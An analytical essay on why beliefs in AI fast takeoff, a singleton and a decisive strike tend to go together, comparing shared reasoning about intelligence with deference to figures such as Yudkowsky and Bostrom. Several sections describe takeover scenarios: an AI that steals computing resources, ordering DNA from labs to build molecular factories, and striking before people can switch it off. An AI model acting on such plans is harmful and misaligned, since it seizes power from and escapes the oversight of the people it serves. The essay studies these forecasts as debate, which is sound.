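# Shared reasoning or shared social origin: why beliefs about a sudden AI takeover go together

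## The three takeover beliefs and the two explanations of why they go together

Foom, the singleton and the decisive strike are three predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) could come to control the world. In foom, or fast takeoff, an AI improves itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world that no rival can check. A decisive strike is a move by which an AI takes control before anyone can resist effectively.

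People who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the other two. This tendency, called the takeover cluster, has two main explanations. The shared-reasoning explanation is that these people accept one view of intelligence from which all three beliefs follow. The social-origin explanation is that they adopted the beliefs together from the same few people, texts and community. The difference matters to anyone who wants to count their forecasts as independent evidence, because a hundred people who each worked through the problem provide more evidence than a hundred who trusted the same author.

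Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His essays led to the rationalist community, which gathers around the website LessWrong and studies how to reason better. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, introduced the term singleton in its present sense and wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The effective altruist community, whose members look for the ways to do the most good, overlaps with the rationalists and has its own forum.

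Yudkowsky argued the case for foom against the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI republished the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Observers now treat the cluster as a school of thought. Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023) contrasted a "Yudkowsky school", which expected a superintelligent AI to take over quickly, with forecasters around the funder Open Philanthropy, who expected people to hand large parts of the economy to millions of AIs of near-human ability.

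### What each belief claims

Foom is a claim about both how fast AI improves and why. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, wrote that at some point in its development an AI becomes able to improve itself, and that these improvements lead to further improvements until its ability is near the limits of the hardware it runs on. One reader replied that an ability to improve oneself need not set off such a cascade. A person can also expect AI far beyond human level and still reject foom. MIRI (2025), in *The Problem*, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, and someone could agree but expect the passage to take several years, with human engineers doing most of the work. Writers have also used different timescales. Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours, while Bostrom's book called a takeoff "fast" only if it took minutes, hours or days, and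 "moderate" if it took months. Someone who expects a four-month takeoff therefore believes in foom as defined above but rejects a fast takeoff as Bostrom defined it.

The singleton is a much broader idea than an AI dictator. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that it must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone had reason to adopt and enforce. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions, which has nothing to do with AI. But he also described a route by which one agency gains a decisive lead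 through a breakthrough in AI and uses it to stop others from catching up. On that route, the three beliefs begin to depend on one another. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, treats the number of superintelligences as a separate question.

Discussions of the decisive strike usually rely on a related term, the decisive strategic advantage, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023) defines as a superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. A strike is the use of that advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, distinguished the two. He assumed no foom, only an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster than the original, and still gave a chance of at least 30% that a single project would gain the ability to take over,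 whether or not it chose to. He later added that the argument contained "a big mistake", so the figure deserves little weight, but the distinction still holds.

Each of the three beliefs could be true without the other two. In a world with three rival AI companies, for example, all three companies' systems might rapidly surpass human ability in the same spring because each advance leaks to competitors within days. If the systems were evenly matched and divided the world's industries among themselves, there would be foom without a singleton or a strike. If the systems instead improved slowly over forty years, governments tired of an arms race might merge by treaty into a federation that controls all three companies. That would be a singleton without foom or a strike. With equally slow improvement, one system might seize a country's government and army overnight during a war, while the other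 two keep it from going further. That would be a strike without foom or a singleton.

The last case avoids a singleton only because the AI's control stops at a border. A single AI that captured the whole world and kept it would be a singleton by definition. The takeover beliefs may therefore go together partly because of how the terms are defined, since a person who pictures the strike as global and permanent has already accepted the singleton belief.

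### Three things that "correlated" can mean

When people call the three beliefs correlated, they may be talking about the future, about individual minds or about a crowd.

Dependence in the world is a relation between future events, and it holds whether or not anyone has thought about them. If an AI can overpower the defenders more easily when it is far ahead of them, then foom raises the probability of a strike (P(strike | foom) > P(strike)).

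Beliefs cluster in people's heads to the extent that one belief predicts another. The political scientist Philip Converse studied this in voters and called it constraint. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines constraint as how successfully an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. For instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed nationalizing private industries. The takeover beliefs show constraint in this sense because people who accept foom are more likely to believe in the singleton than people who reject foom.

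Agreement, which is easily confused with constraint, is how many people give the same answer to the same question. If fifty forecasters accept all three beliefs and fifty reject all three, an observer can use any one of a forecaster's answers to predict the other two, but the group is evenly split on every question. If all hundred accept all three, agreement is total, but constraint is impossible to measure because there is nobody who rejects foom to compare the believers with.

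People also don't always connect their beliefs about things that are connected in the world. Simple arithmetic links government spending, revenue and the budget balance, yet Converse reported that the Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on lower taxes. People can also link ideas that have no logical connection. Visitors who knew the Amish expected a retiring sect to dislike technology, so they were surprised by the Shakers, an American religious sect that combined celibacy, plain dress and common property with great enthusiasm for labour-saving machines. So finding that foom believers also expect a strike would not show that foom makes a strike more likely, and a sound argument that it does would not explain why these particular people believe both.

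### Two explanations, and selection as a third route

Converse's account allows for both explanations of the cluster. He observed that a few "crowning postures", such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, can bind together many specific opinions. The view that intelligence is a general power that an AI could apply to its own design would be such a posture. He also observed that very few people construct a broad belief system, and that everyone else receives it in "packages", which come to look like natural wholes. He distinguished knowing which beliefs go together from knowing why they do. He supposed that most Americans of his day had absorbed the idea that communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter had tried to explain the connection.

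Converse ranked social sources of constraint above psychological ones, and psychological ones above logic, which favours the social-origin explanation. But he was writing about whole electorates. People with a view on foom have often read long essays about it and argued over them, which makes them more like the political elites in his account, who think about their beliefs far more often. He cited an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were significantly more consistent, though nobody had pointed out the connections, so reflection alone can make beliefs more consistent. But Converse also noted that elites experience their own belief systems as logically necessary, even when different systems combine the same ideas in opposite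 ways, so a believer's feeling that a strike obviously follows from foom is weak evidence that it does.

Political scientists have still not settled which explanation is right for political beliefs. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) point out in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that the usual worry about voters with inconsistent ideologies depends on whether consistency comes from principled reasoning or social pressure.

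Beliefs can also cluster through selection, in which people who already accept a view join a group and people who reject it stay out or leave. This requires neither a common view of intelligence nor any influence of one person on another. For example, in an invented population of 800, the three beliefs are unrelated, and each of the eight possible combinations has 100 holders. The 100 who accept all three find one another online and form a community. A pollster then questions 70 members of the community and 70 outsiders, ten from each of the other seven combinations. Among the respondents, 80 of the 100 who accept foom also accept the singleton, compared with 20 of the 40 who reject foom. The two beliefs are strongly linked in the poll even though they are unrelated in the population.

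This result looks like social origin to a pollster who records membership, because the cluster of beliefs coincides with the community. It may look like shared reasoning to an interviewer, because members can give their own reasons, which they had before they joined. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence of what people believed before joining, which a single survey rarely provides.

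The arguments people hear are also filtered. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) urged effective altruists to say whose forecasts they rely on for when advanced AI will arrive. One commenter replied that technical arguments have usually passed through strong filters before a listener hears them, and asked whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments. A person who weighs every argument fairly can still end up with a lopsided view if they hear only one side's arguments.

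These processes can all operate at once, even in the same person. Another commenter on Clarke's post remembered reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and finding that his model of unfriendly AI made sense, but also mostly deferring to him because he seemed so much smarter on the subject. The useful question is how much each process contributes, meaning how much the cluster would shrink if people gave up the beliefs they hold on trust, or if the community had recruited its members at random. These contributions need not add up to 100%, because the processes affect each other. For example, people often read an argument because they trust its author.

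### Being persuaded and deferring

Deference means changing one's belief because of what someone else believes, without assessing that person's reasons. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Epistemic deference* (2023) defines it slightly more broadly, to include people who examine the reasons, find them unpersuasive and change their belief anyway. As Clarke told a commenter, someone who is persuaded by an argument and builds it into their own view has not deferred, even if they heard it from someone else.

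One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that Yudkowsky announced, without giving a reason, that he no longer believed in foom. People who had deferred to him would lose their grounds for believing in it, while those persuaded by his argument would still have the argument, though they might wonder what flaw he had found. Issa Rice makes a related point in the note *Epistemic deference*, using a phrase common among rationalists, that arguments "screen off" authority. This means that once a person has the full story, knowing who told it adds nothing. For Rice, the full story must include the reasoning behind rival positions as well as one's own.

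So a common source does not prove deference. If a hundred people read the same essay on foom and each checks it carefully, their agreement fits the shared-reasoning explanation, though they could still all miss the same error.

Rationalists and effective altruists distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe without giving any weight to what others believe. An all-things-considered view also takes others' opinions into account. Suppose the arguments and evidence alone lead a reader to put foom at 10%, but people she respects put it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. Her 30% may be the better number for making decisions, but if she reports it as her own conclusion, her listeners will count those people's opinion a second time. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* (2022),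 Yudkowsky suggested that name in a 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias.

It is hard to tell in practice whether people hold a view of their own or have borrowed it. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) asked forum users whose views they deferred to, and let them answer that they relied on themselves. They conceded that nobody had said how much effort a person must spend on an assumption before it stops being borrowed, so respondents may have drawn the line in different places. Hanson had raised the same difficulty in 2009, asking whether someone who has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, has an impression or a belief.

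People can check the case for foom to different degrees. One person might know only that experts expect it. Another can repeat the argument about self-improvement, a third can also state the best objections, and a fourth has examined the data on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Even the fourth relies on whoever collected the data, so deference doesn't end at any of these levels. Being able to recite reasons also doesn't reliably show how much someone has checked. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored newcomers to AI safety, gives an example from his own career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a technical reason that he still considers true. He now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did.

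In a companion essay, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen lists signs that someone is deferring without noticing it. One is that an idea comes to mind together with a particular person's name. Another is that whoever holds the idea cannot easily say what would change their mind or what the alternative would look like. He offers these as hints, not proof. They apply more naturally to single claims than to a person as a whole, because a forecaster may have studied the evidence on self-improvement for months but never asked whether a superintelligent AI could defeat every army on Earth.

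## The case that one view of intelligence leads to all three beliefs

The shared-reasoning explanation attributes the takeover cluster to a view of intelligence with four parts. The first is that intelligence is one general quantity, so a mind with more of it does better at nearly every mental task. The second is that a mind can use its intelligence to create more intelligence. The third is that the upper limit of intelligence is far above the human level. The fourth is that whoever has enough intelligence can turn it into any kind of power, such as money, weapons or influence over people. Forecasters who hold this view may expect an AI to defeat every army even if they have never asked whether it could.

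On this view, an AI that becomes good enough at designing AIs improves itself, and the improved version is better at the work, so its ability climbs quickly (foom). By the time a rival reaches the same starting point, the leader is too far ahead to catch. The leader's intelligence gives it better weapons, plans and persuasion than everyone else, so it can stop anyone from challenging it (singleton), and can do so before anyone organizes a defence (decisive strike).

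The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) quoted this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but treated the size of the effect as an open problem. Each step from the view of intelligence to the three beliefs needs at least one further assumption, and a person who rejects that assumption need not accept the beliefs that depend on it.

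### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "linear model" for the idea that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale. They note that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model, because a curve of exponential growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. They doubt that such a quantity exists. A mind's overall score depends on how much each kind of task counts, and equally reasonable weightings can produce very different scores.

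Hanson makes this objection by arguing that a theory of intelligence would be close to a theory of "betterness". People make cars, medicines and cups of tea better through thousands of separate discoveries, so nobody expects a person who studies betterness in general to set off a betterness explosion. For Hanson, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and a mind is good at them because it has many good parts, or modules, so there is no single place to improve it.

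Defenders of foom can reply that many mental tasks, unlike making better tea and making better cars, depend on the same abilities to learn, remember and search. A better learning algorithm might improve an AI's chess, chemistry and salesmanship at once. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence* compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast doesn't explain its muscles or metabolism, but it does rule out a head start as the reason. Intelligence could likewise be a real cause of success even if it has many parts.

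People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*. Hanson accepts the pattern but explains it with modules. Suppose that each of ten tasks uses six of a person's ten modules. People with mostly good modules will do well on most of the tasks, so their scores will be correlated, but no single module improves performance on all ten tasks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is only the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Foom requires something closer to psychological *g*, because strengthening the correlation between an AI's scores wouldn't in itself make the AI more capable.

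AI systems show the statistical pattern even more strongly than people do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 configurations of leading AI models on the same twelve benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% that Krakauer reports as typical for people. But release date alone could account for about half of the variation in the models' leading factor. Newer models are better at almost everything, which would be true whether their developers had improved one general ability or many separate ones. Zhu also found that, with the prediction methods that fit best, several factors predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one did. Krakauer found that the leading component's share fell from 92% to 64% when models specialized in reasoning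 arrived, though he had only eight models for the higher figure and four for the lower.

A single number can still be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score, and these scores predict benchmark results well. The paper also describes an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

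Someone can also expect a takeover without believing that intelligence is one quantity. According to The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. But an AI that beat people on every dimension would be smarter than them however anyone weighted the dimensions. To take over, an AI might only need to be good at AI research and at whatever it takes to seize power.

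Giving up the one-quantity view weakens the connections between the three beliefs. The LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a hypothetical world with separate social, spatial and scientific intelligences, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI there with a scientific score of 98 and a social score of 0 might redesign itself brilliantly but be unable to persuade a guard to open a door. People who think of intelligence this way could believe in foom and have no opinion about the strike.

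### From self-improvement to foom

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain what an intelligence explosion requires. In a pile of uranium, atoms that split release neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before, the reaction dies out, and if each is larger, the reaction grows. The equivalent for an AI is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement it gets by using each improvement to improve itself. If a gain of 10 points leads to a gain of 5, then 2.5, and keeps halving, the total will never exceed 20. If a gain of 10 leads to 12 and then to 14.4, the AI keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit.

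Good's argument doesn't settle which case applies. A machine might design a better successor, which designs a slightly better one, and so on until the gains are too small to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

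Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing power. Engineers might build millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but they would accomplish little more than one would, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in today's economy. No single AI does more than a tiny fraction of the world's research, and growth speeds up gradually. Only the third outcome, the "intelligence explosion", is foom.

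He based his case for high returns partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not seem to require exponentially more effort. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also pointed out that people invented farming, science and computers but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use such gains to improve itself.

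The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that real creatures show no clear tendency to increase their own intelligence as they get smarter. Yudkowsky's point about brains partly answers this, since people have lacked the means to do so. But it also leaves him without any historical example of the process he expects. Firms may be a better comparison, because they can hire cleverer staff and reorganize themselves. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania 2023), Hanson argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly.

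Foom requires short rounds of improvement as well as high returns. In the Chicago pile, each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last, and the activity doubled every two minutes because some neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, Yudkowsky wrote, the same increase per generation would have doubled the activity every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its software in an hour might improve rapidly, while one that needs a new chip factory for each round might take decades. Foom therefore depends on an AI being able to make large gains with hardware it already has or can quickly buy or steal.

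It also assumes there is plenty of room above the human level. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's book, accused him of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom had never said it could be infinite. The reply is fair, because foom needs only a limit far above the human level. But it doesn't address the fizzle, in which smarter machines are possible but have little left to discover.

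### From foom to a singleton and a strike

Foom would put an AI far ahead of people, but to become a singleton it must also stay ahead of other AIs. The usual argument that it would do so relies on timing. Suppose a rival project is six months behind the leader. If the leader goes from human ability to far beyond it in a week, it will have finished long before the rival starts. If the same climb takes five years, the rival will be close behind for most of it and can copy what works. Bostrom expected the gaps between projects to resemble those between countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which were much longer than a fast takeoff would be.

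Hanson's main objection is that the rest of the world keeps improving too. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book on a future of emulated human brains. Hanson wrote that believers in a local explosion imagine a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources. The team finds a powerful set of innovations in AI design and keeps them secret long enough for its AI to become better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined. He compared this to the plot of a comic book about a super-villain. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that should help outsiders too.

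Hanson listed fifteen counterarguments, including that the high-level design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research and that progress in algorithms seemed to depend on progress in hardware. One commenter complained that Hanson's references supported his claims much less strongly than he had stated them, and Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, agreed. Hanson was also writing before large language models, so his history of AI leaves out the systems most people now have in mind. However, his argument that foom need not produce a singleton if advances leak does not depend on that history.

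An AI with an unbeatable lead must also want to use it. Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent will try to bypass any obstacle unless its preferences forbid it, and that this could include stealing poorly defended computers. More resources and fewer rivals would help with almost any goal. But an AI whose preferences did forbid seizing power could leave its lead unused. The AI must also remain a single agent, so if it makes thousands of copies of itself, their goals must not drift apart.

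Showing that people would be helpless is not enough either. *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, warns that people would have nothing to offer in a negotiation with machines superior to them in manufacturing, science, charisma and strategy. Hanson quoted this warning in a 2012 comment on the paper and replied that the same concern applies to any descendants with greater capacities and different values, whatever they are made of and whether their advantage is intelligence or physical strength. It would apply equally to a thousand competing AIs, none of which was a singleton.

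The decisive strike requires the AI to turn thought into physical power quickly. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories. These then build faster processors and other advanced equipment. The plan works only if the AI can predict, without years of experiments, how new molecules will behave. If intelligence is only one factor in progress, as Kelly believes, even a brilliant designer may have to wait for materials, machines and test results. A believer can answer that opponents would have to block every workable plan, since the AI needs only one.

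A lasting lead also weakens the argument for a sudden move. An AI that nobody can catch could spend ten years buying companies and winning over governments. An AI has a stronger reason to move quickly if a rival is close behind or if people might switch it off. So the more confident someone is that the lead would last, the more they need another reason to expect a sudden move.

### Freeborn's model of rational factions

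Even a valid argument would not explain why, after seeing the same evidence, some people accept most of the takeover beliefs and others reject most of them. In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, the philosopher Freeborn (2024) built a mathematical model in which perfectly rational people can divide in this way.

Each person, or agent, in the model assigns probabilities to the same set of hypotheses. A Bayesian network connects the hypotheses. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that the probability of the second depends on whether the first is true, and a table gives the probability in each case. All agents use the same network and tables, so they agree about how likely each hypothesis would be if the others were true, and they receive the same evidence at every step. They differ only in their starting probabilities for the background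 beliefs, which are the hypotheses with no arrows leading into them.

In Freeborn's simplest example, one hypothesis is that the air pressure is low and another is that it will rain. Everyone agrees that low pressure makes rain likely. As evidence of rain comes in, everyone becomes more confident that the pressure is low, and their beliefs converge.

He then added a second background belief, about whether a barometer gives correct readings. People who trust the barometer take a low reading as evidence of low pressure, while people who think it is systematically wrong take it as evidence against low pressure. Freeborn simulated 40 agents whose two background beliefs were unrelated at the start and gave every agent 20 pieces of evidence that the reading was low. The agents formed two clusters, one that came to believe both that the pressure was low and that the barometer worked, and another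 that doubted both. When he added two further beliefs about the type of barometer, a group of 60 agents split into four clusters.

Freeborn distinguished three outcomes. Beliefs can converge, split into factions in which different beliefs become correlated, or spread apart in all directions, which he called general divergence. To tell these apart, he measured the distance between people's beliefs in two ways. The first compares their probabilities for each hypothesis separately, and the second compares their joint distributions, the probabilities they give to every combination of hypotheses. When a population splits into factions, the first distance grows while the second shrinks.

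He proved that rational agents who share the network and tables should never expect general divergence. For two people with joint distributions P and Q over some evidence E and all other hypotheses X, the proof uses the identity

D(P(X, E) ‖ Q(X, E)) = D(P(E) ‖ Q(E)) + expected D(P(X | E) ‖ Q(X | E))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The left side is their total disagreement. It equals their disagreement about the evidence plus the disagreement about everything else that they would expect to remain once they knew the evidence. When both of them learn it, the disagreement about the evidence disappears, so they should expect to end up closer overall. If their separate beliefs nevertheless move apart, those beliefs must become more closely related. This holds only on average, and Freeborn notes that a surprising piece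 of evidence could still drive people apart in every respect.

The takeover beliefs can be put into such a network. Suppose everyone agrees on these invented probabilities. If intelligence is one general quantity, foom has a probability of 80%, a singleton 70% and a decisive strike 60%. If it isn't, these fall to 10%, 20% and 10%. Someone who is 90% sure of the one-quantity view then puts foom at 73%, a singleton at 65% and a strike at 55%. Someone who gives that view only 10% puts them at 17%, 25% and 15%. An observer who knows either person's answer about foom can therefore predict that person's other two answers, even though neither person has influenced the other. If this is the only background belief in the network, evidence for the one-quantity view would raise all three estimates for both people.

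A second background belief can make them diverge. Suppose researchers invent a test of whether AI systems have one general ability, and the result is positive. As in the barometer example, everyone agrees that a sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. Ana and Ben both start out 60% sure that intelligence is one quantity. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that the test is sound, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance.

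| Belief | Both before the result | Ana afterwards | Ben afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is one general quantity | 60% | 87% | 25% |
| Foom | 52% | 71% | 27% |
| Singleton | 50% | 64% | 32% |
| Decisive strike | 40% | 54% | 22% |

Ana and Ben began with identical takeover beliefs, saw the same result and reasoned correctly, but now they disagree about all three beliefs. They disagree this much because Ben thinks a flawed test would get the answer backwards. If he had thought such a test was merely uninformative, the result would barely have changed his beliefs.

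Freeborn's model shows that a cluster of beliefs can form without trust or group loyalty. In a model by James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, by contrast, unrelated beliefs become correlated because people trust those who agree with them. Freeborn's model doesn't show that the takeover cluster formed the way his model describes, and he says it covers only one kind of factionalization. His proof also requires everyone to agree on the conditional probabilities, but much of the argument between Hanson and Bostrom is about those probabilities, such as how likely a singleton would be after a fast takeoff.

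### A shared worldview instead of a shared argument

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2025), in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, gives a broader account of what believers have in common. She compares two stories about AI to a drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. In one story, AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. In the other, from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. She found each story convincing as she read it but had trouble keeping both in mind, although she trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its opposite. She concluded that they were two worldviews.

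Samuel describes a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, evidence, methods of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts interlock, so an outsider may not notice that one of them is faulty. Hanson's description of people who believe in a local explosion fits this picture. He says they often also assume that a few geniuses produce most research progress and that society spends far too little on innovation. Both assumptions make it easier to imagine a small team overtaking the world, though they are separate from the claim that intelligence is one quantity.

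If a critic refutes a necessary premise of a shared argument, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, whereas in a worldview the other parts can make up for the loss. When an AI fails at an easy task, for example, people who already expect a takeover may regard the failure as a gap that the next model will close, and sceptics may regard it as proof that AI has no general ability. Each group then finds the failure consistent with what it already believed. In Freeborn's terms, the two groups disagree about the conditional probabilities themselves, so his proof no longer rules out general divergence.

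Values also matter to a worldview, but not to a forecast. Yudkowsky told Samuel that superintelligent AI is humanity's only hope of colonizing the galaxies. This belief may explain why he cares so much about the subject, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI would improve itself in a week.

Samuel's main evidence that these are worldviews is that she finds them hard to weigh against each other, but readers can also find it hard to weigh two long and complicated arguments. Her article also describes a believer, Yudkowsky, who changed one part of his outlook and kept others. He first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, then turned against building it after concluding that nobody knew how to control it. He still considers superintelligence desirable in principle.

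### What the explanation predicts

If the shared-reasoning explanation is right, people who give up the one-quantity view of intelligence should become less confident in all three beliefs. In the invented network above, someone whose confidence in that view falls from 90% to 10% should lower their confidence in foom from 73% to 17%, in a singleton from 65% to 25% and in a strike from 55% to 15%. The numbers don't fall to zero because people can have other reasons for these beliefs. For example, Bostrom's historical argument for a singleton doesn't depend on AI.

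People who reach the view on their own should acquire all three beliefs, even if they have never heard of Yudkowsky or LessWrong. I. J. Good, who wrote decades before the rationalist community existed, reached part of the view. He predicted an explosion, but the famous passage mentions neither a singleton nor a strike. Although the passage is too short to show that he rejected those ideas, it does show that a person can state the argument for self-improvement without going on to the other two.

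The extra assumptions allow more precise tests. Someone who learns that AI companies cannot keep their discoveries secret has less reason to expect a singleton, but may still believe in foom. Someone who decides that an AI would need years of laboratory work has less reason to expect a sudden strike. If people who change their minds about one of these assumptions usually abandon all three beliefs at once, they probably held the beliefs as a bundle.

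Giving up the belief in foom should change the other two beliefs less than giving up the one-quantity view behind all three. If the person who was 90% sure of the one-quantity view became certain that foom would not happen, their confidence in that view would fall to about 67%. They would then lower their probability of a singleton from 65% to 53% and of a strike from 55% to 43%.

If Samuel is right, however, people who doubt only the one-quantity view might keep all three beliefs, because their other assumptions and their ways of reading evidence would still support those beliefs. When they did change their minds, they would probably also change many other opinions, including those about geniuses, research funding and what humanity should hope for. Someone who came to the one-quantity view without the rest of the worldview might not adopt any of the takeover beliefs.

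## The case that early thinkers and their community spread the beliefs together

According to the social-origin explanation, a few early thinkers combined foom, the singleton and the decisive strike into one story, and their readers accepted all of it and passed it on. Someone who holds this view can grant that there are arguments for all three beliefs, but they doubt that the arguments alone explain how many people hold the beliefs, or how confidently.

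### Yudkowsky's influence beyond his arguments

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, warned other effective altruists against relying too heavily on Yudkowsky. He named Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people who had done most to develop and popularize concerns about AI risk. He worried especially about newcomers, who know less about the range of opinion, and about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have themselves deferred.

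Garfinkel's main evidence was the reaction to "Death with Dignity", a LessWrong essay in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the essay contained no substantial arguments, yet it caused a stir, and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the effect of his arguments. He also noted that some people cite Yudkowsky's reputation as one reason for their views.

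A commenter on Garfinkel's post objected that Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of thousands of words on why AI would be hard to control, many of them in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. Readers of the essay may have been responding to a case they already knew. Another commenter doubted that many people had read those conversations, which were very long and had no summaries. He suggested that people may read the arguments but defer to how Yudkowsky weighs them, because of his status, confidence or emotive style.

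This kind of deference is easy to miss. Someone might be able to explain both the case for foom and Hanson's objection that advances leak to competitors, but rely on Yudkowsky's judgment that the objection is weak. Asking them for their reasons would not reveal that they had deferred to him.

The reaction to the essay is only indirect evidence of deference, because when a founder of a field announces that he has lost hope, even people who disagree with him will talk about it. Garfinkel had no figures on how readers' probabilities changed. The essay was also about extinction, and a person can expect extinction from AI without expecting foom. But Garfinkel pointed out that the classic presentations of AI risk often began with a fast takeoff, derived a decisive strategic advantage from it and based the rest of the argument on that. A reader who accepted the conclusion on trust would probably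 have accepted foom and the strike too.

### A central figure but no central argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, made a broader accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that they could find no standard argument or single text that unified the AI safety community, but that it did have "a central figure", Yudkowsky. They treated his recent book with Nate Soares as the closest thing to a standard case and compared its method to theology. In their view, the book supports its theories about nonexistent, immensely powerful beings with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and makes no predictions that can be tested on today's systems.

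If believers agree on a conclusion but not on the reasons for it, something other than reasoning may explain their agreement. But people can also reach the same conclusion for different good reasons. Doctors who agree that smoking causes cancer may cite different studies. Believers in a sudden AI takeover could likewise share the view that intelligence is a general power without having a standard text that explains it.

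The theology charge is about whether people can test the arguments, not how believers came to accept them. A commenter on the essay replied that an argument about future systems can be sound before those systems exist. Most of the essay also deals with whether AI systems will have alien goals, which is separate from the three takeover beliefs. It comes closest to those beliefs when Barnett and colleagues dispute the book's claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe. They reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and AI systems that pass through a similar stage would give people time to notice problems and fix them. This is an objection to foom and the decisive strike, and it shows that there is an argument for those beliefs that critics can dispute.

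Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp called for more diversity across the whole field of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's most influential approach depended on an unrepresentative moral worldview. People with similar values may adopt one another's predictions more easily, but similar values don't show that they did.

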